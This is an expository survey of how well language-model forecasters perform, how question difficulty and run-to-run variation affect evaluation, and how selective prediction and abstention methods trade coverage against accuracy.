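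Karkar and Chopra describe cases in which news misled a model. One question was whether applications to MATS would open in March. Without news, a model took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opens applications then, and correctly predicted that they would. When given news extracts, which were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, it predicted that they would not. Another model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would probably not exceed 150% by the end of June, but changed its answer after reading headlines about how likely such a rise was. Finding more text about a question therefore does not guarantee a more reliable forecast.

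With 25 questions per topic, each question changes a model's accuracy by four percentage points, and luck could easily shift its accuracy on a topic by ten. The models may also have done well on geopolitics because most of those questions ended in "no". Of the 3,427 resolved Polymarket questions examined in *Hindcast* (2026), 83% ended in "no", so always answering "no" would have been about as accurate on them as these models were on geopolitics.

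The study's Brier scores are best ignored. The models gave a yes-or-no answer and a confidence number, which the scoring treated as the probability of "yes". On the tariff question, one model answered "no" with a confidence of 0.85, apparently meaning it was 85% sure of "no". If the scoring counted that as an 85% chance of "yes", a good forecast got a Brier score of 0.72. This may be why GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of geopolitical questions but had a Brier score of 0.40 on them, much worse than it would have got by always forecasting 50%.

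Li and colleagues ran a larger check on topics, testing six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions. The Claude models only narrowly beat the overall base rate. Sports was the worst topic for all of them except Opus 4.6, with scores between 0.195 and 0.205, and each one's best topic was either weather or geopolitics. We can't tell from these scores where the models were most useful, because Li and colleagues did not report a base rate for each topic. For example, a score of 0.126 on weather would be poor if nearly all the weather questions ended in "no".

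The models tended to miss the same questions. On events after their training data ended, the average correlation between two models' squared errors was 0.62, and 0.75 between two Claude models. Like the shared errors in the Fragile Families Challenge, this overlap isn't evidence that anyone could have identified those questions beforehand. Li and colleagues think the models were hedging in similar ways.

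They also split the questions into thirds by how much money people had traded on them. On events before the end of their training data, the Claude models did slightly better on the most heavily traded third than on the least traded. On later events, they did slightly worse on the most heavily traded third, by 0.005 to 0.019. This is probably because the models remembered famous events they had read about, but famous events are no easier to forecast. A difficulty score based on a model's record with older questions could therefore rank harder questions as easier. The amount traded is also not fully known in advance, since much of the trading may happen shortly before a question resolves.

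A model's memory of similar past markets may still help predict which events it will misjudge. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) reports that models with better memory of the ten past markets most similar to a new one gave forecasts closer to the new market's price. Memory can be tested in advance, but the study measured distance from the price, not from the outcome. A forecast far from the price may be a mistake, or one of the few cases where the model has noticed something that traders missed.

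### Do repeated runs disagree on the hard questions?

How much a forecast varies between runs depends on the model. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examines forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. Over six runs on 150 trials, a typical forecast moved by only about 2 percentage points. But DeepSeek answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of trials in its default mode, and on about a fifth of the 150 it switched between 0% and 100% from one run to the next.

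In a single run, DeepSeek's stable and unstable forecasts look equally certain, so repeating the question adds information that the stated probability lacks. For the other models, a spread of 2 points is so small that the differences between questions may be mostly noise. DeepSeek's Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from always forecasting the base rate. A statistical correction that made its probabilities less extreme improved the score to 0.148. The correction changes every forecast of 100% in the same way, so it can't separate the stable ones from those that would have been 0% in another run.

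Liptay and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch used repeated runs to check that their benchmark's questions were hard but not impossible to forecast. They took 200 questions on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored badly and varied between runs, then had Claude Opus 4.6 forecast each one eight times.

| Runs on the correct side of 50% | Questions |
|---|---|
| None | 89 |
| 1 to 3 | 36 |
| 4 | 5 |
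| 5 to 7 | 34 |
| All 8 | 36 |

The runs fell on both sides of 50% for 75 questions. On the other 125 they all fell on the same side, and on 89 of those (71%) they were all wrong. That high error rate comes mostly from how the researchers chose the questions. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 1,000 events a 20% chance, in every run. About 200 of them happen, and each of those forecasts has a Brier score of 0.64. A researcher who picks the 200 worst scores will find that every run was wrong on every question, even though nobody could have forecast better. Choosing by another model's scores doesn't avoid the problem, because if Gemini's forecast for an event was far off, Opus's usually will have been too.

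Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish surprising events from events beyond the model's ability. A fairer test of run-to-run variation would use all 1,417 questions in the benchmark and check whether error rises with variation.

Runs can also agree because they share a mistake. In October 2025, Nigeria's university lecturers began a two-week warning strike, and a union leader said that there would be "no going back" in the next phase. Opus 4.6 gave a 72% probability in one run and 75% in another that a nationwide strike of at least seven days would follow by the end of the year. No strike followed. A more elaborate system built by FutureSearch gave a probability of 30%, partly because the union usually allows the government several weeks after a warning strike. Comparing Opus with the FutureSearch system would have hinted at the error, but comparing the two Opus runs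 would not. The example shows that this can happen but not how often, because the researchers kept only cases in which both runs made the same error.

Human experts reviewed 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, chosen by score or by how far the agent fell behind the better system. They found serious reasoning errors in only 24. Most of the others looked sound even to people looking for faults, so it is hard to see how the model could have flagged them in advance.

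The better system's written explanations also focused more often on how the forecast might turn out wrong. This was among the three most prominent features of 38% of its explanations, compared with 10% of the Opus agent's. The comparison is between systems, so it would be worth checking whether a single system makes smaller errors on the questions where it does this more.

Disagreement between runs can also guide further research. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents research a question independently. Single runs proved unstable, because an agent might miss a key fact or rely too much on the wrong historical frequency. Asking a model to read all the forecasts and choose a final one did worse than averaging them, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. In the final design, a supervising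 agent identifies the points on which the others disagree and searches for evidence on them. This makes sense if the disagreement comes from missing information, but not if the variation is random or the agents all share the same mistake.

### Difficulty tiers in benchmarks

Chen and colleagues sort questions into thirds by each of their two measures. The entropy tiers are easy, medium and hard, and the disagreement tiers are low, medium and high. Neither measure uses the outcome, so the tiers avoid the problem with the 200 worst questions.

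But the tiers help evaluate the same forecasts that define them. Suppose two systems give an event a 90% chance and a third says 10%. The average is 63% and the entropy is 0.95. If the third system changes to 90%, the entropy falls to 0.47 and the question may move to an easier tier, although nothing about the event has changed. With 23 systems, each has little effect on its own, but several run on the same language model and may shift together.

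The tiers can also hide differences in skill between systems. When every system gives a probability close to 50% on a question, all of their Brier scores will be close to 0.25 whatever happens. In a tier full of such questions, the systems will look equally good even if one is much better at forecasting. It would be cleaner to sort the questions using one group of systems' forecasts and then evaluate another group that runs on different language models.

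Even then, the tiers, like the disagreement that Ramdowar measured, exist only after the systems have made their forecasts, so nobody can use them to choose which questions to research first.

Chen and colleagues also tried a method that applies earlier, when questions are being written. They calculated how often their forecasting system had been wrong on each type of question, then had a language model write new questions of the types with the highest error rates, such as those about exact numbers and thresholds. For a women's weightlifting final with a clear favourite, the original question was who would win gold, and the new one was what the winner's total would be in kilograms.

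The system was right on 60% of the original kind of question and 53% of the new kind, so past errors helped produce harder questions. Its confidence was about as informative on both. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 67.8% of the time on the original questions and 68.0% on the new ones, so confidence still seems to give some indication of which answers are risky when the questions are harder. But the question type wasn't the only change, because the instructions also told the question writer how to make the new questions more challenging. A simple baseline would probably also do worse on a lifter's exact total, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show where the system is least worth using.

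Other benchmarks choose questions in ways that depend on the outcome. *Hindcast* tests whether models can forecast from discussions on Reddit. It includes only the 216 markets where an automated check found that earlier discussion strongly supported the side that won. This ensures that the discussions contain useful evidence, but it removes every case in which they strongly supported the side that lost. A model that always followed the Reddit discussion would therefore do very well on the remaining questions.

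### Catching up with the crowd by choosing harder questions

The best-known early attempt to choose questions for a language model dates from 2024, when models were clearly less accurate than human crowds. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system that searched for news articles, summarized them, and averaged several language-model forecasts after trimming the extremes. They tested it on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms, forecasting each question on up to five dates, and compared the results with the combined forecasts of each platform's users.

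The system scored 0.179 on all questions and the crowd scored 0.149. Halawi and colleagues then looked at forecasts that met three conditions, which anyone could check at the time of the forecast. The crowd's probability had to be between 30% and 70%, the forecast had to be one of the first three on the question, and the search had to find at least five relevant articles.

| Forecasts included | Share of forecasts | System | Crowd | Average of the two |
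|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0.146 |
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 51% | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.233 |
| First three dates | 84% | 0.186 | 0.162 | 0.159 |
| At least five articles | 84% | 0.175 | 0.142 | 0.140 |
| All three conditions | 22% | 0.240 | 0.247 | 0.237 |

The system matched the crowd by selecting harder questions. Its own score worsened from 0.179 to 0.238, but the crowd's worsened by more. Selecting the questions on which the system was most accurate would have put it further behind. Its most accurate forecasts were on questions where the crowd was below 30% or above 70%, and there it trailed the crowd by the most. Judging by the figures, the system scored roughly 0.12 on those forecasts and the crowd roughly 0.05.

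Requiring at least five articles had the same effect, but smaller. The system's score improved slightly, to 0.175, but the crowd's score improved more, so the gap between them grew from 0.030 to 0.033.

The system's lead on the uncertain questions, 0.238 to 0.240, is smaller than the standard error of either score (0.004 for the system and 0.003 for the crowd). When all three conditions apply, the lead is 0.007, with standard errors of 0.005 and 0.004. Halawi and colleagues note that these standard errors are probably too small, because they are calculated as if repeated forecasts of the same question were independent. The evidence supports only a tie between the system and the crowd on these questions.

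A tie with the crowd on the uncertain questions is also weaker evidence of skill than a tie on all questions would be. A forecaster who knew nothing and always said 50% would score 0.25 on the uncertain questions, only 0.010 behind the crowd, but would be 0.101 behind on all questions. When questions are selected because the crowd is close to 50%, almost any cautious forecaster will score about as well as the crowd.

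Cautious forecasts may also explain why the system fell behind elsewhere. Alur and colleagues found that language models tend to forecast too close to 50%, for example giving 60% when 85% would be right. If an event has a 3% chance and a model forecasts 20%, the excess error is 0.029. This habit adds little error on questions that really are close to 50%, and the most on those where the crowd is rightly confident. Moving the forecasts away from 50% is an easy correction, and it could change which questions a model forecasts less accurately than the crowd.

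The system's forecasts contained information that the crowd's lacked, since averaging the two beat the crowd in every row of the table. Using the system when the crowd was between 30% and 70%, and the crowd otherwise, would have scored about 0.148. Averaging the two on every question scored 0.146 and didn't require deciding where the system was better.

Models have improved a lot since then. Alur and colleagues report that their system matched expert human forecasters on ForecastBench. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from active prediction markets, the system was still slightly less accurate than the market, but the average of the two forecasts was again more accurate than the market's alone.

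Researchers have also begun to treat choosing which questions to forecast as part of the forecasting task. According to *TimeSeek* (2026), an AI forecaster facing a market can forecast immediately, search for information first, or accept the market price. Confidence alone is a poor guide to this choice. A model that is 95% sure of an event gains almost nothing by forecasting if the market price is also 95%, while a model that is only 60% sure could improve much more on a market price of 20%, if it is right to disagree.

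## How does abstention trade coverage against accuracy?

Declining the riskiest questions lowers a forecaster's average error, but it doesn't improve any of the remaining forecasts. Whether it is worth doing depends on how much harm a missing forecast does and what people use in its place.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for abstaining comes from C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces it to a 1957 paper in which Chow worked out the best policy for a system that pays a fixed cost each time it abstains. Suppose a forecast has an expected loss of r, abstaining costs c, and the system issues the forecast with probability a. The expected cost on that case is

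ar + (1 − a)c = c + a(r − c).

If r is below c, the cost of a case is lowest when a is 1, so the system should forecast. If r is above c, the cost is lowest when a is 0, so the system should abstain. The total cost is the sum over all cases, so following this rule on each case also minimizes the total.

For a calibrated forecaster who gives an event a probability of p, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p). The forecaster should therefore issue a forecast only when p(1 − p) is no more than c, which puts the cut-offs at

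p = [1 ± √(1 − 4c)] / 2.

If the penalty for abstaining is 0.16, the forecaster should issue forecasts at or below 20% and at or above 80%, and abstain in between. If the penalty is more than 0.25, the forecaster should never abstain, because even a forecast of 50% has a lower expected penalty.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) derives the same rule for quantities such as prices. Under squared error, it is best to abstain when the variance of the outcome exceeds the penalty for abstaining. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the Brier rule is a special case.

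If a system gives only yes-or-no answers and loses one point for a wrong one, a penalty of 0.2 points for abstaining gives the same cut-offs of 20% and 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that such a system only has to determine which side of each cut-off the probability is on. A probability of 88% leads to the same decision as one of 96%.

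*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. Suppose the events that a forecaster puts at 15% happen 35% of the time. A forecaster following the rule would calculate an expected score of 0.1275 and issue the forecast, but the true figure is 0.2675, which is worse than always saying 50%. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each kind of answer. This forecaster might, for example, issue low probabilities only below 5% and keep the upper cut-off at 80%.

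Cheng and colleagues also allow the penalty for abstaining to differ between cases. If people fall back on a baseline when the forecaster abstains, the penalty is the baseline's error. The irreducible error is the same for the forecast and the baseline, so the forecaster should issue a forecast whenever it is closer to the true probability than the baseline is, however uncertain the event. Under a fixed penalty of 0.16, a forecaster who correctly says 50% should abstain. But if the baseline is 30%, abstaining worsens the expected score from 0.25 to 0.29. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), which is about systems that rank options, similarly examines whether the signal behind a threshold measures the right kind of uncertainty.

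### Ten questions

Suppose a forecaster answers ten questions with probabilities of 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 65, 85 and 97%, each equal to the true probability. The table starts with the safest forecast and adds the others one at a time.

| Coverage | Forecast added | Its expected Brier score | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 20% | 97% | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.048 | 0.032 |
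| 40% | 10% | 0.090 | 0.047 |
| 50% | 85% | 0.128 | 0.063 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.160 | 0.079 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.210 | 0.098 |
| 80% | 65% | 0.228 | 0.114 |
| 90% | 40% | 0.240 | 0.128 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.140 |

Plotting the last column against the first gives the risk–coverage curve. Abstaining on the five riskiest questions more than halves the expected score, from 0.140 to 0.063, with no gain in skill, because the excess error was already zero on all ten questions.

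Abstaining can still be worthwhile. If each missing forecast counts as a loss of 0.16, following Chow's rule gives an average loss of 0.111 per question, compared with 0.140 for answering every question and 0.16 for answering none.

People often find it hard to set a penalty for abstaining. They can instead set a maximum selective risk and answer as many questions as possible, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that all three approaches lead to the same strategy, which is to rank the questions by expected loss and abstain on those above a cutoff.

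A forecaster may have to choose at random whether to answer a case exactly at the cut-off. With a maximum risk of 0.07, the forecaster in the example would always answer the five safest questions and would answer the 20% question about 40% of the time. That question's expected score is more than twice the maximum, which is allowed because the maximum applies only to the average.

The forecaster needs to know only the order of the expected losses, not their values. Franc and colleagues show that an error-prediction model, which is trained to predict a system's loss, can learn this order if it has enough examples.

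### The area under the curve

Researchers often summarize a risk–coverage curve by the area under it. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) defines this area as the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. In the ten-question example, it is the mean of the last column, 0.074. If the forecaster abstained at random, the expected risk would be 0.140 at every level of coverage, so the expected area would also be 0.140.

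A small area can come from making few errors or from ranking them well. For right-or-wrong answers with an overall error rate of r, a random ranking has an expected area of r. A perfect ranking, which puts every right answer ahead of every wrong one, has an area of about

r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

Geifman and colleagues describe an image classifier that was wrong on about 29% of all images but only 6% of the half it was most confident about. If its confidence had ranked its answers perfectly, the area under its curve of error rate against coverage would have been 0.048. A classifier that is wrong on only 4% of images would have a smaller area, 0.040, even if its confidence were random. The area alone therefore can't show how well a system's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones.

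Geifman and colleagues try to isolate the ranking by subtracting the area for a perfect ranking. *When should we trust the annotation?* also rescales the result so that 0 means a perfect ranking and 1 a random one. But according to *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), the subtraction does not fully remove the effect of overall accuracy.

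Traub and colleagues also show that the area can improve when accuracy and ranking both get worse. A wrong answer at the top of the ranking counts at every level of coverage, and when coverage is low, there are few other answers to dilute it. The table gives an example with two systems that each give ten answers.

| System | Places of wrong answers in the confidence ranking | Accuracy | Chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one | Area | Alternative measure |
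|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1st, 10th | 80% | 50% | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| G | 4th, 5th, 6th | 70% | 43% | 0.259 | 0.165 |

System G is less accurate and ranks its answers less well, yet it has the smaller area. The last column is the measure that Traub and colleagues propose instead. At each level of coverage, it divides the number of wrong answers given by the number of all cases, including those without an answer. Averaged over all levels, this comes to

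(1 − A) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²,

where acc is the accuracy and A is the chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one. Lower is better, so F now comes out ahead.

The choice of measure also matters on real data. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence signals on six datasets, switching measures changed the top three on five of them. In one comparison, a few confident errors on ambiguous or mislabeled images gave the more accurate, better-ranked system a larger, and therefore worse, area. One badly worded question, or one unlikely outcome after a forecast of 97%, could worsen a forecaster's area in the same way.

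### Why real systems fall short of a perfect selector

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a real system with a perfect selector that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If the system is right on a share a of all cases, the perfect selector is always right up to a coverage of a. Beyond that, its accuracy at coverage c is a/c. They prove that the gap in accuracy between the two is no larger than the sum of four terms:

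- irreducible noise, the errors that even the best possible rule would make on the accepted cases
- model limits, the extra errors that come from a model too simple to learn that rule
- ranking error, the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases
- sampling error, the effect of luck in a limited set of test cases.

In practice, they add an allowance for imperfect training and for changes in conditions.

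If the forecaster in the ten-question example picks the more likely outcome each time, its expected accuracy is 79% on all ten questions and 93% on the safest five. A perfect selector would be right on all five, a gap of 7 percentage points. The whole gap is irreducible noise, because this forecaster knows the true probabilities and ranks the questions in the best order possible beforehand. When events are uncertain, only someone who already knows the outcomes could match the perfect selector.

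The terms can add up to more than the gap. If the forecaster mistakenly keeps the 50% question instead of the 85% one, accuracy on the five kept questions falls to 86% and the gap grows to 14 points. The irreducible noise is then 14 points and the ranking error is 7, for a total of 21, because the loss from keeping the wrong question is included in both. The decomposition is therefore more useful as a list of things to check than as a way to divide the gap among its causes. It also applies only to answers scored as right or wrong, not to Brier scores.

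### What recalibration changes

Recalibration that keeps the cases in the same order does not change the ranking error, because the same cases are accepted at any given coverage. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on image classifiers, a standard correction improved calibration but hardly changed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because it changed the order.

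A correction to yes-or-no forecasts must preserve the order of p(1 − p), not just the order of the probabilities, to avoid changing which forecasts rank as safer. For example, a correction that raises 10% to 20% and 85% to 92% keeps the two probabilities in order, but the safer forecast changes from the first to the second.

Recalibration matters when the cut-off is a fixed probability, because it changes how many cases pass. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested this on a language model's answers to trivia questions. Their system released an answer only if its estimated chance of being right was above a required level of either 65% or 85%. The table combines the results for both levels.

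| Confidence signal | Chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one | Coverage | Wrong among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 77.9% | 71.0% | 35.7% |
| The same, recalibrated | 77.9% | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Separately trained checker, recalibrated | 85.2% | 30.9% | 14.5% |

Recalibration moved the system along the same coverage-accuracy curve, so it answered less often but more accurately. The trained checker ranked the answers better than the recalibrated confidence did, so it released more answers and a smaller share of them were wrong.

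### Setting a threshold from past cases

Forecasters rarely know their true expected errors, so they have to use past results to set the threshold for abstaining. Suppose an agency wants no more than 10% of its yes-or-no forecasts to be wrong. At one threshold, it would have issued 100 past forecasts, five of them wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, but the agency may have been lucky. The Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard statistical limit, gives the highest error rate reasonably consistent with the record. Here it is 10.2% at 95% confidence, so the threshold narrowly fails. With four errors, the bound would be 8.9% and the threshold would pass. Even with no errors, the agency would need 29 past forecasts to bring the bound below 10%, and 59 to bring it below 5%.

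Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. The algorithm in Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) tries only about log₂ m thresholds on m past cases, or ten for 1,000 cases, and uses a bound that holds for all of them at once. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) states that, with high probability over the draw of past cases, the true selective risk is no higher than the target. The proof assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same distribution. *Trading via Selective Classification* (2021) applies the method to trading, where that assumption is doubtful because market conditions change.

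Conformal methods need only a weaker assumption called exchangeability, which means that the past cases and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes a version called conformal risk control, which keeps the expected loss within a set limit. The loss could be 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a correct one or an abstention. To be safe, the method assumes the new case has the worst possible loss. With 99 past cases and a limit of 5%, it would accept a threshold at which four of those cases led to wrong forecasts, since (4 + 1)/100 is 5%.

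With this loss, the guarantee limits wrong forecasts as a share of all cases, including those on which the system abstained. In Terven and colleagues' trivia test, the recalibrated filter released wrong answers to less than 5% of all questions, although 23% of the answers it released were wrong. The share of released answers that are wrong, called the selective risk, is harder to limit because a stricter threshold can raise it by removing right answers, even though it can never increase the number of wrong ones.

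Recent work, including *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) and *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), deals with selective risk directly. Neither paper claims that its guarantee holds when conditions change.

### When conditions change

Suppose 80% of the forecasts an agency issued last year were on easy questions, with an error rate of 5%, and 20% were on hard ones, with an error rate of 30%. Its overall error rate was 10%. If half of next year's forecasts are on hard questions, the overall error rate will rise to 17.5%, even if the rates for easy and hard questions stay the same.

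An agency that knows the new mix in advance can correct for it by reweighting past cases. Counting each hard case 2.5 times and each easy one 0.625 times gives the right estimate, 17.5%. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a bound for this kind of reweighting, but not for weights that have to be estimated from data. Reweighting also can't correct for a kind of event that has no precedent, because there are no past cases to count more heavily.

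A single shock can affect many outcomes at once, so an agency that sets its abstention threshold using 100 questions that all resolved in one calm year has much less evidence than 100 independent cases would provide.

A threshold can also fail on new subject matter even when the ranking still works. Terven and colleagues applied their trivia-trained checker to a second set of factual questions without refitting it. Right answers still outranked wrong ones 78.7% of the time. But only 66% of the released answers were right when the required chance of being right was 85%, and only 54% were right when it was 65%. Under a scoring rule that penalized wrong answers according to the required level, the system did slightly worse than one that never answered. Some of the shortfall came from automatic grading that rejected correct answers. After the researchers corrected a sample of the grades, the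 difference from never answering was small enough to be due to chance.

### Which cases go without a forecast?

In the agency's original mix of questions, the error rate was 10% overall but 30% on the hard ones. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether separate thresholds for different groups can prevent this, using multiple-choice questions grouped by features such as difficulty. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded its limit in up to 47% of trials after a moderate shift in the mix of groups.

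On one benchmark, group thresholds eliminated these violations for two of the three models tested, but reduced coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, the same two models either abstained on everything or still slightly exceeded the limit in some group. The method corrects for the number of groups but not for the 100 thresholds it tries in each, so its protection may be weaker than stated.

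Abstention can make a system less accurate for some people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examines five datasets in which models tend to rely on misleading shortcuts. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have the fluid but no tube. These patients most need the diagnosis because they may not have received treatment.

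Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five datasets. But on one, which tested identifying hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as coverage fell, because the model was often most confident about that group when it was wrong. On another, halving coverage raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. Training models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention greatly reduced these disparities, but it requires knowing the groups during training.

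Abstention can remove forecasts for the events that matter most. Suppose 90 countries each have a 1% chance of an outbreak of fighting and ten others each have a 30% chance. Abstaining on the ten reduces the expected Brier score from 0.030 to 0.010 and keeps 90% coverage, but about three of the four expected outbreaks would be in the ten countries without a forecast. A government that wants to prevent conflict would much rather have those ten forecasts than the other 90. Setting a higher penalty for abstaining on important cases would avoid this. Chow's rule would keep all ten forecasts if the penalty for those countries were above 0.21.

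Abstention can also be abused. Rabanser's *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide its errors or deny service to certain people, while its accuracy stays high. The proposed defence includes auditing the model's calibration, since artificially added uncertainty makes its stated confidence too low for its accuracy.

### Alternatives to giving no answer

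A probability forecaster has less need to abstain than a system that can only answer yes or no, because a forecast of 50% already expresses doubt. For quantities such as growth or temperature, the forecaster can express doubt with a wider range. But *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* warns that when conditions change, the range may have to be so wide that it no longer helps with decisions, and abstaining may then be better.

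Passing a case to a person helps only if the person has information that the system lacks. In the ten-question example, the five riskiest questions have an average expected score of 0.218, which nobody with the same information can improve on. An agency whose analysts can review only 20 cases a week should send them the 20 whose forecasts they are likely to improve most, which may not be the 20 with the largest expected errors.

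It can be hard for a system to choose when to abstain. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained language models to decide, before attempting a maths problem, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. One model chose to solve 82.4% of the problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right, fewer than if it had attempted every problem. A version trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct decision, was right 87.8% of the time.

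A forecaster can also delay the forecast and look for more information. In Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's example, one missing fact makes an event look like a coin toss. Finding that fact would improve the expected Brier score by 0.16, so the search is worthwhile if that gain outweighs the effort. The same search would not improve the forecast of a real coin toss, and a forecaster who knows only that their probability is 50% can't tell which situation they are in.

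## What do abstaining forecasting systems gain in tests?

Forecasting systems that decline their riskiest cases usually make smaller errors on the rest, but simple rules can achieve much of this gain. Keeping the share of accepted forecasts at a target level is harder, because a threshold that works on past data may accept every new forecast or none. Tests of four systems published in 2026 show the size of these gains and how well they hold up on new data.

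### Predicting the size of the next error

*Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* describes a system that predicts how large a forecasting model's error will be before the model makes a forecast. The researchers collected the past errors of two neural networks, NHITS and KAN. They converted each error to a percentile among all errors on the same series, then trained a separate model to predict this percentile from features of the most recent data, such as trend and seasonality. The system abstains when the predicted percentile is above a threshold.

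Percentiles let the model learn from series of very different sizes, but they hide differences in error between series. If errors range from 1% to 5% on one series and from 20% to 60% on another, even the smallest error on the second is larger than the largest on the first.

A more common approach is to abstain when the prediction interval, the range that should contain the outcome, is wide. The study objects that a wide interval doesn't always come with a large error, and that a narrow one can if the model regularly misses some kind of change. The first objection applies to any difficulty score, since even a perfect one predicts only the average error. The second is stronger, because intervals that don't account for those misses will be narrow even where the errors are large.

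The researchers trained the system on series from one forecasting competition, adjusted it using earlier data from another collection, and tested it on that collection's latest data. The table shows NHITS's average error on monthly tourism series, relative to the size of the values. The recent-error rule abstains when the sizes of the latest errors vary a lot, and the perfect selector rejects the forecasts that turn out worst.

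| Target share rejected | Error-prediction model | Recent-error rule | Interval width | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 0.307 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| 10% | 0.284 | 0.290 | 0.310 | 0.256 |
| 20% | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.322 | 0.226 |
| 40% | 0.226 | 0.249 | 0.343 | 0.182 |

At the 40% target, the error-prediction model achieved about two thirds of the largest possible reduction in error, and the recent-error rule achieved nearly half. Rejecting the forecasts with the widest intervals increased the average error. The researchers built these intervals themselves from recent errors, so the result is evidence only against that kind of interval. The same intervals helped slightly on quarterly tourism series.

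### Dropping part of a forecast

A forecast often covers several future steps, such as each of the next ten days, and some steps may be much safer than others. Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horion Time series Forecasting*, compare three ways to abstain:

- full abstention keeps or drops the whole forecast
- partial abstention can drop the later steps
- interval abstention can keep any unbroken stretch of steps.

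Their neural network predicts both the value at each step and its expected squared error. Full abstention adds up the expected errors and drops the forecast if the total is too high. The other two methods subtract a fixed reward for every step they keep, then choose the steps with the lowest net cost. For partial abstention, the system chooses the last step e that minimizes

v₁ + v₂ + … + v_e − γe,

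where v_t is the expected squared error at step t and γ is the reward.

Suppose the expected squared errors for the next four hours are 5, 1, 1 and 6, and the reward for each hour kept is 3. Keeping the first one, two, three or four hours gives a total error minus total reward of 2, 0, −2 or 1, so partial abstention keeps the first three. Interval abstention keeps only the second and third hours, which gives −4. This could happen after a road accident, when delays are hard to predict at first but traffic should be back to normal later. A higher reward makes the system keep more time steps, so the researchers adjust the reward on a separate set of series until average coverage reaches the target.

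The tests of these methods covered 24 datasets. In one, made up of electrocardiogram recordings, the system forecast the last 10 of the 140 readings in each recording. The table shows the mean squared error on the steps where the system did not abstain.

| Method | 70% coverage | 80% coverage | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full abstention | 0.059 | 0.068 | 0.084 |
| Partial abstention | 0.042 | 0.053 | 0.070 |
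| Interval abstention | 0.042 | 0.053 | 0.070 |
| Always forecast only the first steps | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.083 |
| Drop forecasts with wide intervals | 0.082 | 0.092 | 0.104 |

Forecasting only the first seven, eight or nine steps needs no estimate of uncertainty, and it did about as well as full abstention. Partial abstention did better than both because it can depend on which recordings are hard to forecast as well as which steps are.

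Across all the datasets, partial abstention had an average error 7% lower than full abstention, and interval abstention reduced it by another 2%. Interval abstention's advantage over partial abstention was larger on a few datasets. On sensor readings from a Sony robot dog, for example, its error at 70% coverage was 0.279, compared with 0.337 for partial abstention. Forecasting only the first steps was usually the worst of the four methods.

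Stradiotti and colleagues don't report the error at full coverage, when a system forecasts everything, so their results can't show how much abstaining helped. The comparison with interval widths is also uncertain. The rival systems trained their own forecasting networks in different ways, so some of the difference may come from better forecasts rather than better choices about which ones to keep.

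### Checking related forecasts against each other

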